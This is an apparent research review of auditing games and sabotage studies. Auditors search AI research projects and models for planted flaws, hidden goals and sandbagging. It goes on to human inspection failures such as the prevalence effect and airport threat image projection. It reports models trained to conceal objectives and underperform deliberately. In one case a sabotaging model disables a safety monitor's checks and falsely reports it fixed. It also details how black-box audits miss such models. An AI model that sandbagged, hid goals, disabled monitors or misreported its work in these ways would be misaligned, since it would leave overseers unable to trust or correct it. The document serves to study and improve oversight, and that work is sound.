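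The saboteur had planted three major flaws and three minor ones. One major flaw was a badly chosen training setting, and the other two affected which cases the project tested and how it scored them. All five auditors fully identified the bad setting within 30 minutes, although one gave a less complete diagnosis in the final report. None identified either of the other major flaws. One auditor partly identified one minor flaw, and nobody noticed the other two.

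Shenoy and colleagues think the bad setting was easy to find because the saboteur made the mistake of trying other settings late in the project. The saboteur expected this to make little difference, but the results improved noticeably, which led the AI audits and then the people to the flaw.

Counting only whether auditors found something wrong would give this project a detection rate of 100%, but across the five final reports they fully identified a flaw in only 4 of 30 opportunities. A developer who corrected the bad setting and then trusted the result would still have been relying on a project with two major flaws. An auditor may feel that the job is done after finding one serious problem, much like a peer reviewer who recommends rejection. But these auditors had a reason to keep looking, because they had been asked for five guesses.

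The guesses would also be hard to act on. For sabotaged projects, 64 of the auditors' guesses matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. Median confidence was 30% for the matching guesses and 20% for the others, and the two ranges overlapped a lot. A research team using one of these reports would usually have to work through several wrong suggestions, with little guidance on which to try first. Some of the wrong suggestions might still be improvements, since an auditor may find a real bug that nobody planted. Shenoy and colleagues didn't test the proposed fixes, so they can't say how often an audit would have led to the right conclusion.

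### AI auditors

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the projects to nine AI models, each with two different sets of instructions. The three best at identifying flaws did better than the average person, at least in this sample:

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Difference from people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | +14.4 points (−6.0 to 33.9) |
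| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | +9.9 points (−2.4 to 22.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | +8.4 points (−1.8 to 16.7) |

All of these intervals include zero, as do those for the differences in AUROC. When the researchers resampled the ten research questions and gave half credit for partial identification, each of the three models beat the people in at least 94% of the resamples. So the models are probably better at identifying flaws, but the study is too small to be sure. These are also the best three of nine models, and picking the best results tends to exaggerate an advantage. Some of the others did worse than the people. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 11.8% on major flaws with the same half credit, compared with 25.2% for people.

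Most of the differences in conditions should have favoured the human reviewers. Unlike the AI auditors, they could run experiments, read the supplied AI audits, and learn from feedback that gave the correct answer after each project. But they could only use models released by 1 June, which excluded Astra and Fable 5.1. The comparison is therefore partly between a newer model working alone and a person working with an older one.

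The researchers had also developed the AI auditors' instructions using projects from the first four questions, which could have inflated the models' scores. When they left those projects out, the three models still scored higher than the people on both suspicion and identification.

The supplied audits' own scores suggest that people added little to finding flaws. A single audit by Claude Opus 4.8 scored 27.9% on the major flaws, again with half credit for partial identification, and the two audits together scored 38.2%. People given both audits scored 25.2%. They could submit only five guesses, so they had to choose between the AI's suggestions and their own, and they seem to have dropped some of the correct ones. By contrast, the contractors who started from CriticGPT's code reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone.

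Many auditors may have paid little attention to the supplied audits. Nearly all the auditors used AI agents, but when they described which tools had been useful, they mentioned the supplied audits in only 21 of 93 reports. They may have had good reason to be sceptical, because most of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Across the nine models, 191 suggestions about sabotaged projects matched a planted flaw and 876 didn't.

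### What several audits find together

Different auditors often found different flaws, so combining their reports helps. Shenoy and colleagues gave each flaw the best grade it had received in any report in the group. On the 17 major flaws, with half credit for partial identification, the scores were as follows:

| Reports combined | Score on major flaws |
|---|---|
| One person | 25.2% |
| Two people | 37.9% |
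| Three people | 45.4% |
| All three to six people | 50.0% |
| One from Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.1% |
| One person and one from Fable 5.1 | 52.0% |
| Two from Fable 5.1 | 55.9% |
| One each from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.6% |

A second person raises the share of flaws found by 12.7 points, and a third raises it by 7.5. If all the flaws were equally hard and people found them independently, two people would find roughly 44% (1 − 0.748²) and three about 58%. The real gains are smaller because auditors tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. In the finetuning project, five people together found one of the three major flaws, no more than one person found alone. Astra and Fable 5.1 each found a second, and no human or AI auditor found the third.

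Adding a person to Fable 5.1 helped slightly less than running Fable 5.1 again with different instructions. But people fully identified one flaw that no AI auditor identified even in part, and the models found several that no person had. Even when the researchers combined every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 flaws were still not fully identified, including five of the major ones.

Litvak likewise found that combining different systems catches more errors than running one system repeatedly. Running the same model three times on his psychology papers found no additional errors, while combining all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. This is probably because a second run of one model usually finds the same errors, unless its instructions change what it checks.

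Several short audits may also work better than one long one. Three people's 30-minute reports together scored 39.0% on the major flaws, compared with 25.2% for one person's 90-minute report. This is partly because auditors sometimes dropped correct guesses as they went on. Of the 22 full identifications at 30 minutes, only 13 were still full identifications at the end. But three short audits would take more total work than one long one, because three people have to get to know the project and write a report, and the audit times exclude writing. The auditors also knew they had 90 minutes, and might have worked differently with only 30.

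All the combined scores are upper limits on what a team could get from these reports, because they depend on someone picking out the correct guesses. The researchers did this with the list of planted flaws, which a real team would not have. Three auditors with five guesses each would give the team up to 15 suggestions, most of them probably wrong. The team could test each one by correcting the supposed flaw and rerunning the experiment, though this might be slow and expensive for a large project.

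### Sabotage or an honest mistake?

Unlike a peer reviewer, who only has to show that a paper is flawed, someone looking for sabotage also has to decide whether the flaw was deliberate, and ordinary research contains many flaws. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study in which an AI tool counted an average of 5.9 objective errors in each paper it checked from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, up from 3.8 in 2021. Some of these may be false alarms, but some are surely real.

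Shenoy and colleagues wanted this difficulty in their test, so they didn't remove errors from the honest projects. These projects were genuine efforts made with limited resources, and they could include bugs or doubtful decisions. Shenoy and colleagues think the honest projects reached the right conclusions, but they didn't verify this independently. An auditor who gave an honest project a high probability of sabotage may have found a real mistake and wrongly thought it was deliberate. The false-alarm rate of 35% at the 50% threshold therefore doesn't distinguish imaginary flaws from real ones.

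An auditor can also find the sabotage but take it for an honest mistake, since a bad choice of method looks the same whether the researcher made it on purpose or through ignorance. One sabotaged project was about planting hidden behaviour in a model through its training data, and the saboteur reached a negative result by leaving out a better method. One of the three auditors fully identified the problem, but all three put the probability of sabotage below 50%.

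How much the motive behind a flaw matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A company deciding whether to believe a result needs to find the flaw, and the motive makes little difference. The motive matters most when the company is deciding whether the AI system that did the research is safe to use, but a single flawed project may not be enough to establish it.

An unexpected conclusion is weak evidence of sabotage, because honest results often surprise researchers too. Before six of the honest projects, three or four researchers predicted the answers to the main questions. Weighted by importance, 40% of their answers were right, 28% partly right and 33% wrong.

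Auditors did not become more suspicious when the sabotage did more damage. Three language models rated how far each sabotaged report's conclusions departed from those of the honest report, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the auditors' suspicion (r = 0.10). This estimate is very uncertain because there were only 12 sabotaged projects, but it doesn't support the hope that auditors will at least notice the worst cases.

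### One saboteur and unpaid success

All the sabotage came from one person, so the results partly measure that person's skill and habits. Another researcher, or an AI system, might plant flaws that are easier or harder to find. Two of the 12 sabotaged projects were also nearly identical. Shenoy and colleagues describe the study as a calibration point and don't claim to have measured how detectable sabotage is in general.

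The saboteur had some advantages that a real one might lack. The researcher playing this role had unlimited time to think and had already done each project honestly, so they knew the right answer and which conclusion to aim for. The prediction results suggest that this knowledge was useful, as do the sabotage plans written before the honest projects. In five of the ten sabotaged projects with a recorded plan, the researcher later dropped the plan's first idea.

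In another way the saboteur had a harder job, because the rules required an attempt on every question, while a real saboteur could behave honestly whenever sabotage would be too obvious. Shenoy and colleagues looked at what would have happened if the saboteur had used only the two attacks they expected to be hardest to catch. No human or AI auditor identified the flaws in either one, even partly. But the auditors were no less suspicious of these projects, and the human AUROC was 0.75. With only two attacks, neither result is reliable, but they suggest that auditors may sense a problem they can't find.

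The stated 50% chance of sabotage was close to the actual rate, since 55 of the 104 audits were of sabotaged projects. Real auditors would have no such figure and would probably expect much less sabotage, which could make them less willing to object and perhaps less thorough.

Auditors also received no bonus for catching sabotage, partly because Shenoy and colleagues thought one might encourage cheating that would be hard to detect. A bonus might also have made auditors search harder, so the study may underestimate how well they can catch sabotage. An AI company could pay its auditors such a bonus, although it often wouldn't know whether an audit was right.

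Shenoy and colleagues think more experienced auditors might also do better. Among the 15 auditors who had a score for major flaws and answered a questionnaire, those with more experience of machine learning or AI safety didn't clearly score higher, but some experience categories contained only one or two people. Auditors also didn't clearly improve with practice, even though they learned the truth after each project. But many of them did only a few audits, and a company could give its own auditors far more practice.

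## Audit teams searching a model for a planted secret

The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues searched finished research projects, where every planted flaw was somewhere in the files. In an auditing game, a red team instead trains an AI model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the property is. The blue team can question the model as often as it likes, so it can produce new evidence, which a peer reviewer usually can't. But the model may behave normally in thousands of conversations and show the property only when someone raises the right subject.

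### A hidden goal that three of four teams found

Later games build on one from Anthropic, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's secret goal was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting flaws in how they score answers. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the goal.

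Three of the four teams succeeded, a high rate for such an open-ended search, but four teams are too few to measure the rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The game also included no model without a secret goal, so it can't show how often such teams would wrongly report one.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the secret, so it is hard to test what helped them find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this by giving the same challenge to AI agents many times. Examining the model's internal activity with interpretability tools and searching its training data by meaning were key to the agents' success. One agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Human teams may not depend on the same tools, because the agents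 sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### Two sandbagging models among five

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which some models had no planted secret and the auditors had to identify those too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team produced five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they did worse on some tests than they could. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The red team could restore the two models' full performance with a password, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three were not sandbagging, though two of them had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

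The blue team saw the models' results on tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. It could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could study the models but not train them. In the second it had another 80 and could train them too. It gave these probabilities of sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
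|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

If a probability above 50% counts as a flag, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It wrongly flagged all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. In total, it classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it even reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

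Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance, but there were too few models to show that. Tossing a coin for each model would produce two or fewer correct answers half the time. The team also probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one. Still, nothing in the result suggests that these auditors could reliably tell the two kinds of model apart.

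### Which methods worked

The team relied most on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and these worked badly. Auditors who read Cedar's answers found nothing suspicious, because the red team had trained it to resemble a weaker model. But the honest models often looked suspicious to them. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra parts that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of that size, so they were suspicious when it repeated steps that had already failed.

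The team also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, on the theory that a sandbagging model's score would jump. One prompt raised Oak's hacking score by 8 percentage points, and the team correctly became suspicious of Oak. However, the honest models' scores jumped too, sometimes after prompts that should have made no difference.

White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, did better. Probes for deception gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to some of the models' harmless habits, and the auditors couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception, so they gave the results little weight and trusted Cedar, which the probes had correctly picked out.

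In the second phase the team trained models on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for a large improvement. Cedar improved so much, on so many tests, that the team became almost certain it was sandbagging. The team didn't have time to train Yew at all. It missed Oak because time ran out before it tried this training with the hacking test. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. But models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and so did the small comparison model on a reasoning test, so an improvement of that size isn't proof of sandbagging.

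### Removing a fault without finding it

Unlike most oversight, this kind of training does not depend on detection. One correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, and a developer could train every model this way without knowing which ones are sandbagging. If an honest model also improves, that does no harm, because the developer only wants to know the model's real ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers investigate using such training on tests of dangerous abilities, and that researchers keep working on white-box methods as a second layer of defence.

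The treatment requires a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training on one test also did almost nothing to reveal Oak's sandbagging on another, and a real sandbagging model might resist training in ways that these password-controlled ones did not. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that finding sandbagging would still be useful because it could be a sign of other deception. A developer who removes sandbagging without noticing it would lose that warning.

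### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

Auditors did much better in a January 2026 game that also used five models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't train them to hide it from auditors. The other two were honest. An automated agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models and wrote reports on them. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models without knowing which was which. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each honest model, so he classified all five correctly.

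The agent on its own had reported only one saboteur, and Bowman had to read individual conversations to catch the other two. The agent's summaries of single conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the agent condensed thousands of summaries into one report and a few average scores. An organisation that reads only the overall report could miss sabotage that its own system had already flagged.

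Open sabotage also leaves better evidence than sandbagging. When someone asked one of the sabotaging models to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. One such conversation is enough to cause alarm, while a wrong answer to a test question could come from any weak model. Treutlein and colleagues accept that sabotage would be much harder to find if it always looked like an honest mistake.

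This game was harder than a real audit in one way, because even the honest models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. If they hadn't, the audit teams could have identified all three saboteurs from the average scores alone.

### Automated auditors and human teams

AI agents can repeat an audit many more times than human teams can. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

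| Auditor | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | The hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 game | 3 of 4 |
| One AI agent | The same hidden goal | 13% |
| Many AI agents with pooled findings | The same hidden goal | 42% |
| One AI agent that could only chat with the model | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 35.5% |
| One AI agent with the best extra tool | The same 56 models | 58.0% |

The human teams were clearly better than a single agent at finding the hidden goal. If each team had had a single agent's 13% chance of success, at least three of the four would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. With the pooled agents' 42% chance, this would have happened about a fifth of the time, so the teams' lead over the pooled agents could be luck. The agents' success rates may also be too high, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agents.

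In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought people were still the best at this work. That may no longer be true, since in the research audits by Shenoy and colleagues, the best models of 2026 identified more planted flaws than the average person did.

The overall rates also average over large differences between secrets. With chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across the four models with that behaviour, but it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A company could also get very different success rates for the same auditor depending on how it planted the secrets. Averaged across the tools, success was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from sample conversations and then received stronger training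 against confessing.

### What access to the model's insides adds

Outside auditors often have only an ordinary chat window, which would have ruled out the most useful methods in the sandbagging game. The AI Security Institute says external evaluators often lack the access that probes and training require. When Anthropic researchers built an open copy of the model with the hidden goal, simple black-box methods didn't uncover the goal, but one internal feature was active when the model exploited flaws in a reward model's scoring. Nobody ran a game with this copy, so it's unclear whether auditors would have understood what the feature meant.

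Internal access helped less on the 56 models. White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. In one case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a tool that picks out internal features, and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 runs.

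Some failures came from how the agents used their tools and evidence. They never tried one simple tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. In other runs, they had a summary that plainly described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but they took this for flattery and missed the behaviour. The human auditors who discounted a correct probe had a similar problem, so better access will help only if auditors know which evidence to believe.

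Searching the training data may look more useful in a game than it would be in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues' method of teaching a model through documents is based on the 2025 game. If auditors can search those documents, a good search may lead them straight to a description of the secret, whereas nobody has written such a description of a bad habit that arises by accident.

### Auditors who expect a secret

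Testing for a suspected behaviour is much easier than working out which behaviour to suspect. When researchers told another of Anthropic's agents which behaviour to test for, it built tests that correctly separated models with and without that behaviour in 88% of runs. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) reports that, in a game with much simpler neural networks, auditors using one family of methods always picked the compromised network out of a pair, but they had hints from the red team. Even without hints, auditors who know that one of two networks is compromised have an advantage over a company examining a single new model that may have nothing wrong with it.

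Expecting a secret can also lead auditors to find one that isn't there. The 56-model test can't measure this because every model had a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tried an automated auditor on a Llama 70B model with no planted behaviour, the kind of model Sheshadri and colleagues had started from. The auditor read replies the model gave under three sets of instructions, and it could answer that there was no secret. It reported a secret in 92% of its attempts when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, and in 51% and 47% under the other two sets. The supposed secret was usually vague, such as a wish to keep users engaged.

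These false-alarm rates would make the auditor's reports nearly useless by themselves. Suppose the auditor caught every real secret and had a false-alarm rate of 47%, the lowest of the three. If one model in a hundred had a secret, only about 2% of the auditor's reports would be correct (0.01 ÷ [0.01 + 0.47 × 0.99]). A person could dismiss many of the false reports for being vague, but might also dismiss a real secret that the auditor had described badly.

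A game without difficult innocent models can make auditors look much more discerning than they are. In the practice round of the sandbagging game, for example, the innocent models had no odd habits and the sandbagging models were simpler. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one sandbagging model, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations.

### From planted secrets to real ones

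A few games can reveal a weakness in an audit more easily than they can establish that it is reliable. Cedar's success in the first phase shows that a serious black-box audit can approve a sandbagging model. Bowman succeeded with all three saboteurs, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, even for saboteurs of this kind. Taylor and colleagues draw the same lesson from their ten models and single blue team, and do not estimate how often such audits succeed.

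Running thousands of automated audits would narrow these intervals, but only for planted secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the secrets they planted may be too easy to find, because brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. The red team trained its models to sandbag directly, so they didn't have to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to plan its sandbagging could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal the plan, or harder, because it might adapt when auditors tried to expose it.

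Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted in language models and tested its causes by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading the models' internal activity predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the conversation. Predicting these results is a different task from finding a secret, but the finding is another reason to doubt that success with such tools on planted secrets will carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

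Anthropic says its agents found several notable behaviours in Claude 4 models before release. It also says that one of these agents, with a person reviewing the conversations it produced, had found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Only the second result is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many behaviours the agents missed in Claude 4.

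## Why a detection rate from a test may not hold in daily work

Anthropic's result of seven out of ten applies only to behaviours planted in test models, and every detection rate from a planted-error experiment is limited in the same way. Faults are also usually much rarer in daily work than in a test, which changes both how often a reviewer's objections are right and how many of the faults the reviewer notices.

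### How many errors remain after review

If 1% of outputs were faulty and the experts who checked EduPanel's scores did as well as they did in the test, they would catch 44 of the 100 faulty outputs in every 10,000. They would also flag 990 sound ones, so only about 4% of their flags would be right.

A flag doesn't fix anything by itself. Let r be the chance that someone corrects a flagged fault, and q the chance that someone spoils a sound output after a reviewer has challenged it. With N outputs, a base rate p, a detection rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

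errors after review = N × [p(1 − Hr) + (1 − p)Fq].

The first part counts old errors that remain and the second counts new ones. Without review there would be Np errors, so review reduces the total only if

q ÷ r < Hp ÷ [F(1 − p)].

The right-hand side is the odds that a flag is correct, which are 44 to 990 here, or about 0.044. If the organisation corrects 80% of flagged faults, the results look like this:

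| Challenged sound outputs that someone spoils | Old errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| 1% | 35 | 10 | 75 |
| 3.6% | 35 | 36 | 100 |
| 10% | 35 | 99 | 164 |

Review starts to do harm when people spoil more than about one in 28 of the sound outputs they challenge. In the EduPanel test, where a quarter of the items were faulty, the same 80% correction rate would have reduced the total even if the experts had spoiled every sound score they challenged. The same reviewers could therefore pass a test and make matters worse in daily work. (This counts all errors equally. A hospital might reasonably accept several trivial new errors to prevent one fatal one.)

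The research auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues would produce even less useful flags. At the 50% threshold, they flagged 55% of sabotaged projects and 35% of honest ones, so if 1% of projects were sabotaged, the share of correct flags would be

(0.545 × 0.01) ÷ [0.545 × 0.01 + 0.347 × 0.99] ≈ 0.016.

A flag would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to only 1.6%. A company that audited 1,000 projects would have to investigate about 349 flagged projects, of which five or six would be sabotaged. For half of the flags to be correct, auditors could flag no more than about 1% of honest projects, even if they caught every sabotaged one.

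Shenoy and colleagues offer the 1.6% as an illustration rather than a forecast, because auditors who expected less sabotage might behave differently. Research on other kinds of inspection suggests they would.

### People miss more when there is less to find

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect. People also decided much more quickly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

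False alarms tend to fall as misses rise, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* shows this pattern in novices and radiologists. In signal detection terms, people seem to need more evidence before they object. The calculations above assume that H and F stay the same when faults become rarer, so they probably predict too many catches and too many false alarms.

Suppose the EduPanel experts kept the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.13) but became more cautious, flagging 2% of sound outputs instead of 10%. Their detection rate would fall from 44% to about 18%. In 10,000 outputs with 100 faults, they would catch 18 faults and challenge 198 sound outputs. About 8% of their flags would be right, twice the earlier figure, so a manager who tracked only that percentage would think review had improved.

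The best evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening, where three or four in every 1,000 women have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session. WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

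Wolfe told WBUR that the 30% rate doesn't measure the radiologists' usual performance, because many of the cases were difficult. The difference between the two rates is more informative, since the cancers were the same. But rarity may not explain the whole difference, because radiologists who read 100 cases for a study presumably know it's a test and may have fewer interruptions.

Adding more reviewers may not help if they all become more cautious. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, and the students knew this, the average student missed 51.1%. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer has a chance h of catching a fault, and reviewers err independently, a majority of three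 catches it with probability

h³ + 3h²(1 − h),

which is less than h whenever h is below one half. An organisation could instead act on a single objection. Three such students would then catch up to 87% of the cancerous cells, but they would also combine their false alarms.

A particular kind of fault can also be rare because there are many kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Someone who checks AI-written code may see ordinary bugs every day and never see sabotage, so a good record on bugs may be weak evidence of how well they would catch sabotage.

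*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses when lesions were rarer, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some misses in laboratory tests may also come from pressing the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing "absent" and answer too fast, which is less likely when a reviewer has to write a report.

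Most of this research is about finding objects in images, so the effect may not carry over to checking an argument or a program. If it does, the detection rates from many experiments on AI errors are too high for daily work, because between a quarter and a half of the items in those experiments were faulty. Anthropic's test of permission prompts was closer to real conditions, with only one dangerous command per session. Its testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, who saw unsafe requests half the time, rejected between 45% and 76%. The two groups differed in many other ways, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

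### Wandering attention and warnings that fade

Boredom may explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering. Fatigue would presumably make this worse. At the airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), security staff usually changed position about every 20 minutes, so nobody watched the X-ray screen for long at a stretch. Few people who approve an AI agent's actions have such a schedule.

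It is hard to make people search properly for something they don't expect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to remove the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Researchers have made people wait before answering, and have used eye tracking to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

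A warning may also be less effective in daily work than in a test. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half of the projects were sabotaged, and the auditors had good reason to believe it. A company can't honestly tell its own staff this. If it says sabotage is possible but unlikely, staff who find none for months will probably start to discount the warning.

One solution, which airports already use, is to keep testing people while they work, so that they know any item could be a test but never know which ones are.

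### Fake weapons in real luggage

The technology is called threat image projection. While a security screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fake item. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

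Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, add that a screener who doesn't react within a set time gets a message saying that they missed a projected image. Screeners therefore get feedback whether they catch a fake, miss one or raise an alarm when there is none. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate for projected images is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

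The threat images projected into baggage X-rays don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener could therefore score well partly by learning to recognise unrealistic images.

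Buser and colleagues checked the scores against covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through security. They had four years of data from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected images and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their hit rate on projected images, which rose to about 90% by the later periods.

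The scores still helped compare people. A screener whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% pass rate to about 85%. The difficulty of the covert test mattered more, because the odds of passing the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the simplest. A detection rate of 79% therefore depends on the airport's choice of tests as well as its staff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but it's impossible to tell whether those screeners were worse without knowing how hard the items were to find.

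The airport data also lack a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate sensitivity or response bias, or tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from screeners becoming more willing to reject bags. Screeners may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year and many stayed in use for a long time. A company that planted faults in AI output would also have to keep making new ones so that reviewers didn't learn to recognise them.

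### Planted faults change how people search

Planted items can measure performance, but they can also reduce the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that all contained a T, and told students after each one where it was, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the average detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

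But the benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O, and every extra trial contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials. A reviewer who regularly finds planted calculation errors may similarly look harder at calculations without getting any better at noticing that an important experiment is missing.

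Epping and colleagues tested a similar method on DiagnosUs, a website where people label medical images that companies use to train AI. The site mixes images with known answers into the real work and gives feedback on them. In the real work, 20% of the white blood cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. The researchers describe the result as a better balance between misses and false alarms, so part of the gain probably came from people being more willing to label a cell cancerous.

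It's unclear whether planting targets always raises false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, with bursts of frequent targets, did. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but their students rarely raised false alarms to begin with. Planting also isn't necessarily better than adding a second reader. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

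A detection rate measured with planted faults applies only while the planting continues. If an organisation measures a good rate and then stops planting faults to save money, reviewers may go back to missing more faults.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Software testers have used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose someone plants S faults in a program, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural ones. If planted and natural faults are equally hard to find, reviewers should find about the same share of each. With N natural faults in total,

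s ÷ S ≈ n ÷ N, so N ≈ nS ÷ s.

For example, if reviewers find 8 of 20 planted faults and 12 natural ones, the estimated total is 30 natural faults (12 × 20 ÷ 8), of which 18 are still in the program.

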